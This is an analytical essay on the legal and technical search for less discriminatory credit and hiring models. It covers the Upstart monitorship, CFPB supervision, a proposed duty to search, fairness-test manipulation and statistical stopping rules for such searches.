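Relman Colfax's second report (2021) found that Black and female applicants in early 2021 had lower approval rates than white and male applicants, but only the ratio of Black to white approval rates was below the threshold of 0.90. A year later Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate, but again only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The exact ratios are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60. Some groups also faced higher interest rates, but the differences were smaller than the monitor's threshold for prices.

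The monitor did not adjust these comparisons for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness, because a fairer measure might work just as well. A low ratio was therefore a reason to look for alternatives, not proof that Upstart had broken the law. The monitor also found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race, which suggests that there was no obvious variable to remove.

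### How the search worked

The monitor's technical team, from the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistical consultancy BLDS, built a copy of Upstart's prediction model and searched in four steps:

1. An optimisation program selected a subset of the variables Upstart already used and dropped the rest.
2. The team tuned the model's settings for that subset and retrained it.
3. They measured the new model's error and its disparities, then repeated the process for many other subsets.
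4. They retrained promising candidates in Upstart's own systems and ran the predictions through the pricing and approval stages.

The team could train only on applicants Upstart had already approved, since nobody knew whether the rejected ones would have repaid. If the baseline model had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, an alternative that would have approved them did not score any better for it.

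A model that helps one group can hurt another, so the monitor set rules in advance. It would not recommend a candidate model that pushed another protected group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsened a ratio already below 0.90, or made predictions meaningfully less accurate for another group. In one of the monitor's hypothetical cases, a candidate that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98 passes. A candidate that lowered the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90 would fail, however much Black applicants gained.

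Some threshold is necessary, because otherwise the tiny loss to women in the first case could block a large gain for Black applicants. This one is abrupt, however, because it would allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 but not a much smaller fall from 0.91 to 0.89.

### How much accuracy an alternative could lose

Upstart judges its models by a confidential measure that reflects both default and early repayment. The monitor called it the Error Metric, and a lower value is better. To calculate it, Upstart randomly divides its past borrowers into equal parts, or folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, repeats this until every fold has been used for testing, and averages the results.

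The average depends partly on which borrowers happen to land in which fold. Using five folds, Relman Colfax's third report (2022) estimated its standard error at 10 points. By the monitor's reckoning, a fresh set of folds would give an average within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor adopted the narrower range as its equivalence margin, so an alternative was good enough if

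error of the alternative ≤ error of the baseline + 10 points

The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed the baseline model, so Upstart could hardly claim that an alternative within the same range failed to meet its needs.

This margin depends on how much testing the developer does, which is a weakness. A standard error shrinks as the number of results grows, and with the 15 folds that Upstart used, the monitor calculated a margin closer to 5 points. The monitor considered this too narrow because the additional results were not independent. Even so, a developer that measured its models more precisely would have fewer alternatives to consider, although an extra point of error would cost it just as much.

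### What the search found

The monitor ruled out most candidates because they made too many errors or did not improve approval ratios. It focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within the 10-point margin | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, reaching at least 0.90 |
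| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have increased its revenue at its partners' expense. But the profit estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are exactly right, so any disagreement with the baseline tends to count as a mistake. The monitor had evidence that the baseline predicted too many defaults.

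Model 2 was as good as the baseline at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

The monitor also tested whether small differences in error persist. It trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points worse, and the alternative beat the baseline on two of five subsets. This suggests a modest disadvantage in testing can almost disappear when conditions change. The evidence is weak, though, because the team had used data up to 2021, including the 2019 loans, to decide which variables to drop.

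The monitor wrote that it would probably have recommended Model 2, although it had not checked whether predictions became less accurate for another group, which was one of its own conditions. Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

These results only partly support the premise that equally good alternatives exist. Both candidates scored worse than the baseline. There was a less discriminatory alternative with a margin of 10 points, but the monitor reported none with a margin of zero. It later wrote that, in its experience, some loss is common because developers optimise the baseline for the same measure used in the comparison.

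It is also hard to judge from this case how much time and effort a search takes. In its first report, the monitor scheduled seven more by October 2023, but it published only three of them, the last in March 2024. Some of the delay came from elaborate safeguards for confidential data, which a company searching among its own models would not need. Any search still has to be fast, because one that takes longer than the time between model updates will find alternatives to a model that is no longer in use.

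### The impasse over small losses

Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), the company improved the disparity testing it does before every update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and applied the rules on trade-offs between groups. It also developed its own search technique, in which a second model analyses the first model's disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Citing costs, Upstart planned to use this technique mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

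But Upstart rejected the monitor's margin. Upstart compares two models on the same folds and calculates the difference between them on each, at least 15 times. A fold full of unpredictable borrowers raises both models' errors, so taking the difference removes much of the noise. Suppose the baseline's average could easily vary by 10 points, but an alternative does 5 points worse on every fold. The monitor would treat the two as equivalent because the alternative falls within the baseline's range, while Upstart would reject the alternative because it is consistently worse.

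Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. But the legal question is whether the difference in accuracy matters to a legitimate business need, and a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor was right about that, though random variation in test results doesn't measure business importance either.

Upstart's own practice is a better guide. It typically updates its model only if the new version improves the error by at least 1 point, because smaller gains do not justify the expense. By that standard, Upstart could not reasonably reject an alternative for being half a point worse. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points is harder to dismiss because it is well above that threshold.

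Upstart argued that it needs the most accurate predictions possible because the banks and investors that supply its capital are highly sensitive to errors. Some other lenders will accept a fairer model if a standard measure of accuracy drops by less than 5%. The monitor warned that a lender that insisted on equal performance would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". It conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

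Upstart instead suggested offering lower interest rates to traditionally disadvantaged applicants through a special purpose credit program, which federal law permits. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the program. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved, as Upstart (2024) and the groups acknowledged in a joint announcement.

Relman Colfax did not report that Upstart deployed Model 2, Model 4 or any other alternative from the monitor's search. Upstart said its own stricter approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

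The final report asked regulators to say how lenders should search for alternatives and how to decide whether one adequately meets a business need. It also urged them to review lenders' testing routinely and to publish data on other kinds of loans, as they already do for mortgages.

### What the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders

In 2017 and 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart no-action letters, in which it said it did not intend to bring a discrimination case over the company's model. The 2020 letter required Upstart to research less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart later asked the CFPB to end that letter so that the company could change its models.

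In 2023 Patrice Ficklin, who led the Bureau's fair lending office, called rigorous searches for alternatives "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". Ficklin added that lenders should regularly test their models and update them to reflect less discriminatory alternatives. The monitor cited these informal remarks in arguing that lenders needed more detailed guidance.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, reported that examiners had found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at the credit card lenders they reviewed. The examiners then searched for alternative models themselves, using open-source software that automatically adjusts a model to reduce disparities. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce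 disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

This is encouraging evidence that alternatives exist and that a lender can find them with readily available tools. But the Bureau did not name the lenders, say how many models it had reviewed, publish any measurements or report that any lender had deployed an alternative.

The Bureau also examined car lenders, and some of their models had more than a thousand variables. The lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without assessing by how much. In effect, they applied a margin of zero to each variable, so even a negligible gain in accuracy could outweigh a large disparity.

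Examiners directed the card lenders to search for alternatives using methods suited to the complexity of their models, and to document the results and the reasons for their final choice. These instructions applied only to those lenders, and the Bureau has since changed its position.

Even at its most demanding, the Bureau did not publish a numerical margin. It told the card lenders to document the business needs their models served and to set their own benchmarks for meeting those needs. A lender could presumably choose the benchmark Upstart had insisted on, search thoroughly and conclude that no alternative met it.

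## The 2024 proposal for a legal duty to search

The CFPB let card lenders set their own benchmarks, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on one. Black and colleagues proposed a more general rule in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2024. The rule would specify who must search, how much effort they must make and what they must record, but each firm would have to justify its own equivalence margin, the difference in performance within which it treats two models as equal. Two of the five authors, Koepke and Hsu, had been on one side of the Upstart dispute, as technical advisers to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship.

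### Why alternatives exist and developers miss them

The claim that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists rests on probability. A developer that was not looking for the fairest of many equally accurate models is very unlikely to have picked it. However, the fairest model might be only slightly fairer than the baseline. Black and colleagues count a model as less discriminatory only if it reduces the selection-rate gap meaningfully, and they accept that nobody can guarantee a large reduction. But they cite an experiment on a criminal risk assessment tool in which researchers found models that reduced the racial gap in selection rates by more than 10% while staying within 1% of the baseline's accuracy.

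Developers miss such models because of how they build and choose models. Black and colleagues compare development to a tree in which every decision leads down one branch. An early decision, such as which variables to use, leaves much of the tree unexplored. The developer then usually picks the most accurate model it has found, and nothing in this process favours the fairer of two accurate models. Even a deliberate search can end too soon. FairPlay, a company that works with lenders, reportedly found no suitable alternatives in 100 searches but did find some in 300.

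A person harmed by a model is much less able than its developer to search for a better one, partly because there may be no record of the developer's choices. Even if she got everything she needed through a lawsuit and found a better model, the lender could still object to the cost of switching, which it would have avoided by searching before deployment. The search at Upstart took almost two years, even with the company's cooperation.

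### Two legal routes

The first route is through the courts. At the second step of a disparate-impact case, the defendant already has to prove business necessity. Black and colleagues would also require it to prove at that step that it made a reasonable search. They draw on *Lorillard*, the Uniform Guidelines and the ordinary meaning of "necessary". An employer would still have to show that its model measures skills relevant to the job, and a plaintiff could still propose her own alternative at the third step.

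They argue that courts could adopt this reading in employment cases without new legislation. In housing, HUD would probably have to amend its rule, and in credit the CFPB could rewrite its regulation or its examiners' manual. The argument from the word "necessary" is weakest in credit, where the lender must show only that its practice "meets a legitimate business need", because a model can meet a need without being the only one that does. The authors concede that courts have not yet broadly adopted their reading of the second step, as a favourable review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out.

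The second route is regulation. Lawsuits come after the harm and depend on victims to detect it, whereas a regulator could require a search before deployment. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could treat a failure to take reasonable measures against discrimination as an unfair trade practice, and treat firms that follow set procedures as compliant. A duty to search would also require firms to act on the disparities that audits find, whereas most proposals for auditing algorithms only require firms to document them.

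In July 2024, regulation looked like a promising route. Oxford Law Blogs' *Less Discriminatory Alternatives* interpreted the CFPB's latest fair lending report as making lenders responsible for the search. The Bureau later changed its position, which shows that a duty based on agency guidance is fragile. Still, regulation could reach companies that the civil rights statutes do not cover, and lawmakers could adapt it more easily to other harms.

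### What a reasonable search involves

Black and colleagues would require every firm to have four processes in place:

1. Collect or estimate the demographic information needed to measure disparities, and protect it.
2. Measure disparities before deployment and regularly afterwards.
3. Search for alternatives, and record why the search stopped where it did.
4. Decide when to adopt an alternative, and put it into use.

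A firm would automatically fail the duty if it lacked any of these four processes, and could still fail if it carried them out badly. The first process would require some changes to existing law, because federal rules generally forbid lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants about their race or sex. A firm would also have to search again whenever it retrained the model, the model's disparities changed, or researchers found better methods.

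To search, a developer tries different choices at several stages of development and measures each resulting model's disparity as well as its accuracy.

| Stage | Example of a choice to vary | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the target | Whether 12, 16 or 20 weeks of missed payments count as a default | Low if the firm already has the data |
| Collecting data | More records from poorly represented groups | Often high, but may improve accuracy |
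| Selecting variables | Different subsets of the available variables | Low, especially if automated |
| Tuning the model | Settings that reduce disparity as well as error | Very low for simple models |

Changing what a model predicts can have a large effect. In research on tax audits, models that predicted how much money people had failed to report, instead of whether they had underreported, selected fewer Black and lower-income taxpayers for audit. But two models that predict different things have no common measure of accuracy, so this method is hard to reconcile with a definition of alternatives that requires equal performance.

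How much a firm must spend would depend on the cost of each measure, what research has shown to work, and the size of the disparity, with a larger disparity justifying more expense. A firm could not use money already spent on a model it built without considering disparities as a reason to refuse an alternative. It would have to make any investment that paid for itself, such as collecting another variable that reduced the disparity and improved accuracy enough to cover the expense. Beyond that, it would have to follow the best practices in its industry, so that no competitor could gain an advantage by skipping the search.

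Best practice is a poor guide in an industry where nobody searches yet. Black and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tying best practice to independent research, which can show that a method works before most firms use it. Some methods need few resources. For example, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "minimum viable" search in which an organisation compares different types of model for fairness and accuracy, either before or instead of fine-tuning one type. The paper demonstrates this search on American mortgage data from 2021.

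Other searches would take much more computation. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose models assess written answers and video interviews. They consider those models too sophisticated for the company to train enough of them to capture the range of possible outcomes. Black and colleagues call the extra computation modest for the relatively simple models common in lending, hiring and housing, so their estimate is of little use for judging how much computation a search among frontier models would take.

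### How a lawsuit would work

Black and colleagues imagine a woman who sues a lender because she believes a racially discriminatory model rejected her. She would first show that the model approves disproportionately few Black applicants. The lender would then have to show that the model serves a legitimate business need, justify how it measures performance, and prove that it made a reasonable search before adopting the model. The lender might produce records of how different combinations of variables affected the gap between groups. She could reply that the lender had skipped an easy and obvious step, such as comparing the racial disparities produced by models it had already built.

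If the records showed that the lender had found a fairer model and rejected it, the lender would have to convince the court that business necessity required the more harmful one. If it succeeded, and its search was reasonable, the woman could still propose an alternative the lender had missed. The lender would then have to adopt her alternative, but it would not be liable for failing to find it earlier. She could also recover her lawyers' fees, which would make such challenges easier to afford.

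The proposal would most affect a lender that had never searched for a fairer model. That lender would lose at the second step even if a search would have found nothing. This is defensible if fairer models almost always exist. It would be much harder to justify for a harm such as deception by a language model without similar evidence that less deceptive models are common.

### Where the proposal stops

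The duty would apply only to employment, housing and credit. Black and colleagues leave out criminal justice, which they think raises different concerns. They also limit the duty to predictive models, because a developer can compare models using the same numerical measure, while many ordinary business practices have no such measure.

A search would not excuse a system that nobody should use. Otherwise, a firm could use a well-documented search to make a bad system look legitimate. Tenant-screening software, for example, relies mainly on criminal records, eviction records and credit scores, and Black and colleagues argue that discrimination has distorted all three. A fairer model trained on the same records would not solve that problem, so the landlord should use different information or another way of choosing tenants. A firm should also find another method if even the best available model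 is too inaccurate for a decision with serious consequences.

### Proving a negative and knowing when to stop

A duty of reasonable effort avoids HUD's objection about proving a negative, since a defendant would have to prove only what it did. Black and colleagues add that, for predictive models, there is rarely any doubt that alternatives exist, so the question is how much to spend on finding them. Alternatives may also be easier to detect than HUD assumed. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) tested a method on consumer finance data and say it detects alternatives reliably.

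A harder problem is that the search has no natural end. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), also recognised that many models can perform equally well. By Black and colleagues' account, they considered it wholly impractical to find the least discriminatory model for a complex dataset, and therefore unfair to penalise an employer because a plaintiff later found one the employer had not known about. They would let a plaintiff win only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the less discriminatory model, though a court could still order the employer to change its model for the future.

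A standard of reasonable effort addresses the complaint about fairness, because an employer that searched properly would not be liable for what it missed. It is much less useful to an engineer who has to decide when to stop searching. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas found that the mathematical and computational obstacles to an efficient search are "weak" in a formal sense, but neither group specifies how many candidates are enough. In FairPlay's case, a lender that stopped after 100 searches would have found nothing and could not have known that 300 would succeed.

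### The incentive not to look

The rule that Scherer, King and Mrkonich favoured would penalise employers for what they learned. Guidance that the EEOC issued in 2023 created a similar risk by warning employers that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm they had considered during development "may give rise to liability". This was sensible advice for firms that had already found such an algorithm, but it gave firms still deciding whether to look for one a reason not to.

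The lending example shows how a duty to search would change the bank's position. The middle column gives that position if the bank is liable only for alternatives it considered and rejected.

| What the bank does | Liability without a duty to search | With a duty to search |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | Protected | Loses its defence |
| Searches properly and finds nothing | Protected | Can defend Model A |
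| Finds Model B and adopts it | Protected | Protected |
| Finds Model B but keeps Model A | Its records are evidence against it | Its records are evidence against it |

If the law doesn't require the bank to search, searching can never improve its legal position and may worsen it. A duty to search would change this because the bank would lose its defence if it never searched.

A duty would not remove the problem entirely. The bank might choose a search that was unlikely to find anything, and searching more thoroughly than the law required might only create more evidence against it. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating firms that follow an approved procedure as compliant, but that protection would have to depend on what the bank did with the results.

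### Accuracy and business value

Two equally accurate models may not be equally valuable to a lender, because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. A default may cost the lender far more than turning away a good customer. Lenders also set interest rates based on each applicant's probability of default, so they may care more about keeping overall credit risk the same than about the number of correct predictions. Black and colleagues cite the consultant Richard Pace on this point.

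They reply that a lender can add such conditions and still have many models to choose from, although each condition reduces the number. They would not let the lender define performance simply as net revenue, because it could then reject almost any fairer model on vague commercial grounds. The lender would have to justify both its performance measure and its equivalence margin.

This helps guard against conditions that a lender invents to avoid adopting an alternative. But lenders use models to make money, and a court could not reasonably ignore good evidence of a large loss. Cases where the loss is real but moderate will be harder.

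Accuracy scores can also be misleading because developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, so the test repeats any errors in the original records. The pool of applicants may change after deployment, too. Both problems make it harder for a lender to justify rejecting a fairer model over a tiny difference in accuracy.

### Tests that flatter a model

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show in *D-Hacking* that overfitting can make fairness scores unreliable too. They named the problem d-hacking after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. A developer may d-hack deliberately or without realising it.

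In one experiment, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, roughly twice that of the other types. But on one division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer that reported only that result could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. On German credit data, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, but the smallest on one division, 0.8 points.

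A model can also be much less fair in a new place. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained a logistic regression model on one area of Boston and tested it on another, the gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The model's accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a developer that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had improved. *Fairness hacking* (2024) examines how people can manipulate fairness measurements to hide discrimination.

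Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis and check fairness as rigorously as performance. These precautions would make it much harder to present a lucky result as a successful search. However, a complete record would also include every fairer model that a developer found but did not use, which strengthens the incentive not to search.

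### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

Even if a firm chooses the fairest model it can find, some people's outcomes will depend on which model it picked. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* cites an estimate that the choice among good linear models affects the predictions for 44% of defendants in a well-known dataset for predicting reoffending. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues object that legal work on multiplicity, including Black and colleagues', has considered only models' overall behaviour. If many employers use the same hiring model, an applicant it rejects may be shut out of a whole industry, even though an equally good model would have selected her.

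Black and colleagues argue that no single model is objectively correct, so nobody can legitimately expect a firm to use a particular one. They use this argument to defend the search against the charge that it is itself discriminatory. It is a good answer to a man whom Model A would approve and Model B would reject, but it does not help a creditworthy woman whom Model B still rejects.

Some philosophers favour deciding at random when models disagree. The people surveyed for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* liked that option least, and also strongly opposed using one model without considering the others. They preferred to have a human expert decide. A duty to search would allow firms to use human experts in this way but not require it. These arbitrary outcomes occur whether or not a firm searches, so they are a reason to give applicants further protection,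 such as human review, rather than to reject the duty.

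## Experiments on what a search finds and when to stop

Black and colleagues' proposal does not settle how much fairer the alternative models are or how many a firm should try before stopping. Computer scientists have studied both questions, mostly with small models and public data on loans, incomes and jobs.

### The limit that accuracy sets

In the earlier lending example, half of the men and half of the women were creditworthy, so a perfect model would approve both groups at the same rate. Real groups often repay at different rates. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women would repay. A model that makes no mistakes has a selection-rate gap of 20 points, and the bank can close the gap only by making mistakes. It could approve 20 women who would not repay or reject 20 men who would. Either way, the model gets 20 of 200 decisions wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

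Laufer and Raghavan prove a general version of this limit. They score a model by its utility to the firm:

U = TPR − λ × FPR

TPR is the share of creditworthy applicants the model approves, FPR is the share of the other applicants it approves, and λ is the weight the firm gives to bad approvals. A model with no gap and at least the baseline's utility exists if, and only if, the baseline's utility is no higher than

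U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where BR₁ is the higher. In the example, with λ equal to 1, U* is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. A bank whose model is 80% accurate is well below this limit. If the model were 95% accurate, the bank could halve the gap to 10 points but could not remove it without losing accuracy.

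A lender can therefore argue that accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable only if its model is already extremely accurate. But the theorem assumes the lender can choose which applicants to misjudge, which would require knowing in advance who will repay. It therefore doesn't show that training would produce a fairer model.

The search is also computationally hard, even for a bank that knows the true repayment rate of every type of applicant. Approving each type widens or narrows the gap by some amount, and the bank needs a set of types whose effects cancel out. This resembles the subset-sum problem of picking numbers from a list of positive and negative integers so that they add up to zero. Laufer and Raghavan prove that finding a less discriminatory model is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

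However, the paper also gives a fast method that comes as close as the bank likes to the smallest possible gap. A lender that missed a large improvement therefore could not claim that finding it was too hard to compute. It might still lack the information, because the fast method also assumes full knowledge of the applicants.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) examines how fair a model is likely to be if its developer ignores fairness. The paper treats a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions for N people, which gives 2^N possible models, and keeps those whose accuracy is within ε of the best achievable. In theory and on three datasets, a model drawn at random from this set was much less fair than the fairest model in it. This is good support for requiring firms to search deliberately, but the comparison probably overstates what a firm would gain,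 because no training procedure could produce some of the models in the set.

The set grows very quickly as ε increases, so Dai and colleagues advise companies to use the largest equivalence margin their business can accept. They add that a company should be ready to lose that much accuracy, because with a large dataset the average model in the set loses that much. For example, among 200 applicants, there are about four times as many ways to make exactly 40 mistakes as to make exactly 39, so most models that make at most 40 mistakes make exactly 40.

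### What searches have found

Gillis and colleagues searched across all models of one simple type, so their result did not depend on luck. These linear models multiply an applicant's characteristics by fixed weights, add up the results and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. An optimisation program finds the weights that give the smallest disparity without wrongly rejecting a larger share of creditworthy applicants, or wrongly approving a larger share of the others, than the baseline model does. This is stricter than matching the baseline's accuracy, because the new model cannot offset more mistakes of one kind with fewer of the other.

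The program can also prove that no linear model does better. This partly answers HUD's objection to making anyone prove a negative, since a lender with a simple enough model could produce such a proof. However, the proof covers only one type of model and one set of applicants.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three situations: ordinary lending, a lender that has tightened its standards, and a population in which fewer people repay. They measured the difference between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejected. In two datasets the groups were men and women, and in the third, people with and without much credit history. The program found a fairer model in all 18 audits and proved that it was the best linear model in 14, often within minutes. In 15 of the audits, the improvement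 held up on new data.

The improvements varied widely. On data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the program reduced one baseline model's disparity from 13.9 points to 3.3 and made both kinds of mistake slightly rarer. When fewer people repaid, it could reduce the same baseline's disparity only to 9.5 points. In the income data, the baseline's disparity was never above 2.5 points, so it could not fall by much.

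One of the largest improvements, on German credit data, looks implausibly large. The new model removed a disparity of 12.3 points and rejected no creditworthy applicants, while the baseline had rejected 36% of them. The program was fitting 56 characteristics to only about 200 people, so it had probably nearly memorised them.

An outsider could run this kind of audit without the baseline model itself. The audit requires data on the relevant applicants and the baseline's overall error rates, which a plaintiff might obtain through a lawsuit. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* considers outsiders with even fewer resources. It uses scaling laws, formulas that predict how large models will behave from experiments on small ones. In principle, an auditor could use them to judge whether a large model has a fairer alternative without training another model of that size.

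A lender can also retrain its model many times and keep the fairest version. Laufer and Raghavan tested this on the same German data and on census data from 1994, where the task was to predict which of 32,561 Americans earned more than $50,000. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by changing the random seed or by taking a new random sample of the training data. To imitate a search, they drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap between men and women on one part of the data, and tested it on another part. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen version with the average version on the census data.

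| Model and method | Change in gap | Change in utility | Trials in which the chosen version proved the fairest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |

The reductions in the gap are statistically significant but mostly small, and changing only the seed produced the smallest. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the fairer version also had higher utility. With logistic regression, the firm would have lost slightly more utility than it gained in fairness.

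On the German data, which cover only 1,000 people and start with a small gap, none of the changes was statistically significant. The chosen version was the fairest of the 100 in 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, compared with the 1% expected from a random choice.

### Improvements that disappear on new data

Almost any model is easy to beat in hindsight. Laufer and Raghavan describe a rule that approves everyone in a bank's old records who repaid, and everyone who applied after the bank began using its model. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no bank could use it to make decisions. A large neural network can do something similar by memorising its training data. Laufer and Raghavan would therefore count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if one could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as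 the baseline, and significantly less discriminatory, on people outside its training data.

A plaintiff also has information the bank lacked, because she can see who applied after the model went into use. Suppose two models looked equally fair during development and the bank picked one arbitrarily. If later data favour the other model, the bank has a good reason to switch. But the bank did nothing wrong when it made that choice, so holding it liable would be unfair.

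*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, suggests that a court could find a firm's search reasonable if the firm retrained one type of model several times and chose the version that measured best before deployment. The firm would not have to predict who will apply. A plaintiff could still object that the firm had trained its model on data from one country and used it in another, or that a different type of model would have been fairer. The court would have to settle the question of model type case by case.

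The last column of the table shows a problem with the rule that Scherer, King and Mrkonich favoured, under which an employer is liable only for fairer models it considered and rejected. A firm that searches through 100 versions rejects 99 of them. Even on the census data, in 70% of trials, the search among random forests with different seeds passed over the version that later proved fairest. Laufer and Raghavan warn that it may be unwise to punish firms for this. Their warning doesn't apply to a firm that rejected a model whose measured gap was clearly smaller at the time, and a court could use good records to tell the two situations apart.

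### Alternatives that leave borrowers worse off

The legal test for an alternative does not require it to be good for applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that some alternatives pass this test and still leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose a lender charges so much interest that a bad loan costs it half of what a good loan earns, while a default harms a borrower twice as much as a good loan helps. The lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, all of whom will repay. An alternative model approves 15 more women, of whom 5 will repay and 10 will default. The lender's profit doesn't change, because the 10 bad loans cost it what the 5 good ones earn, and the selection-rate gap falls from 30 percentage points to 15. But if a good loan is worth 1 to a borrower, the additional women gain 5 and lose 20 in total.

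A court or regulator could prevent this by also requiring that an alternative not harm consumers. Laufer and colleagues find that this extra condition adds little computation. The firm also does not need to know exactly how much a default hurts a borrower, because an alternative that is better for borrowers at both the lowest and highest plausible values of λ is also better at every value in between.

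An AI developer that selected its models for safety could make the same mistake. The model that scores lowest on one harm might cause more of another harm on which the developer did not compare the models.

### A rule for when to stop

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, in its version of May 2026, answers the objection that a search has no natural end, at least for the simplest kind of search, in which a firm keeps retraining with new random choices. The rule has five steps:

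1. Estimate what it costs to train one more model and what it is worth to reduce the selection-rate gap by one point. The cost divided by the value is γ, the smallest expected improvement that justifies another model.
2. Train a model, discard it if it is not accurate enough to deploy, and otherwise measure its gap.
3. Keep the model with the smallest gap so far.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the improvement to expect from one more model.
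5. Stop if the bound is below γ. If not, go back to step 2.

If a model costs $100 and each point is worth $1,000, for example, γ is 0.1 points.

The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer knows neither number, but it can put a bound on both. The improvement cannot be larger than the gap that remains, because the gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the chance that the next one is better is at most

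p_t = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the risk of error that the developer accepts. With α at 0.05 and five models, (t − 1)/α + 1 is 81. The fourth root of 81 is 3, so the bound is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The table gives further values and multiplies each by a remaining gap of 5 points.

| Models trained | Bound on the chance that the next is better | Bound on the expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
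| 5 | 67% | 3.3 points |
| 11 | 41% | 2.1 points |
| 101 | 7% | 0.37 points |
| 1,001 | 1% | 0.05 points |

The proof works for any distribution of gaps because it uses only the order in which the models rank. Let V be the true chance that a new model would beat the best so far. If V is still at least θ after t models, then all t models missed a target that each had a chance θ of hitting, and the probability of that is (1 − θ)^t. A gambler who bet on those misses at fair odds would have turned $1 into 1/(1 − θ)^t dollars. If the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1, the winnings after t models are

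∫₀^V dθ/(1 − θ)^t

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into more than 1/α dollars is at most α. p_t is the value of V at which the integral equals 1/α. Because the limit on the chance of winning that much applies throughout the game, the developer can check the bound after every model and stop whenever it likes.

The bound of two in three is cautious, since a sixth model has on average only a one in six chance of beating the first five. It is this high because the first five could all have been unusually poor. Even a developer that committed in advance to training exactly five models could only lower the bound to 45%, because five models are too few to show much about the sixth.

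The rule assumes that each model comes independently from the same random procedure. The procedure may choose model types or settings at random, but those choices may not depend on earlier results. The rule doesn't cover an engineer who adjusts the method after each attempt, or successive checkpoints of a single run, which tend to resemble each other.

The developer also measures each gap on limited data, so the best test result is usually partly due to luck. The rule assumes that this luck does not shrink as the search goes on. A developer can get tighter bounds by also assuming that better models become steadily rarer as the gap approaches zero. The expected improvement when a model wins is then at most half the remaining gap, which halves every figure in the last column of the table.

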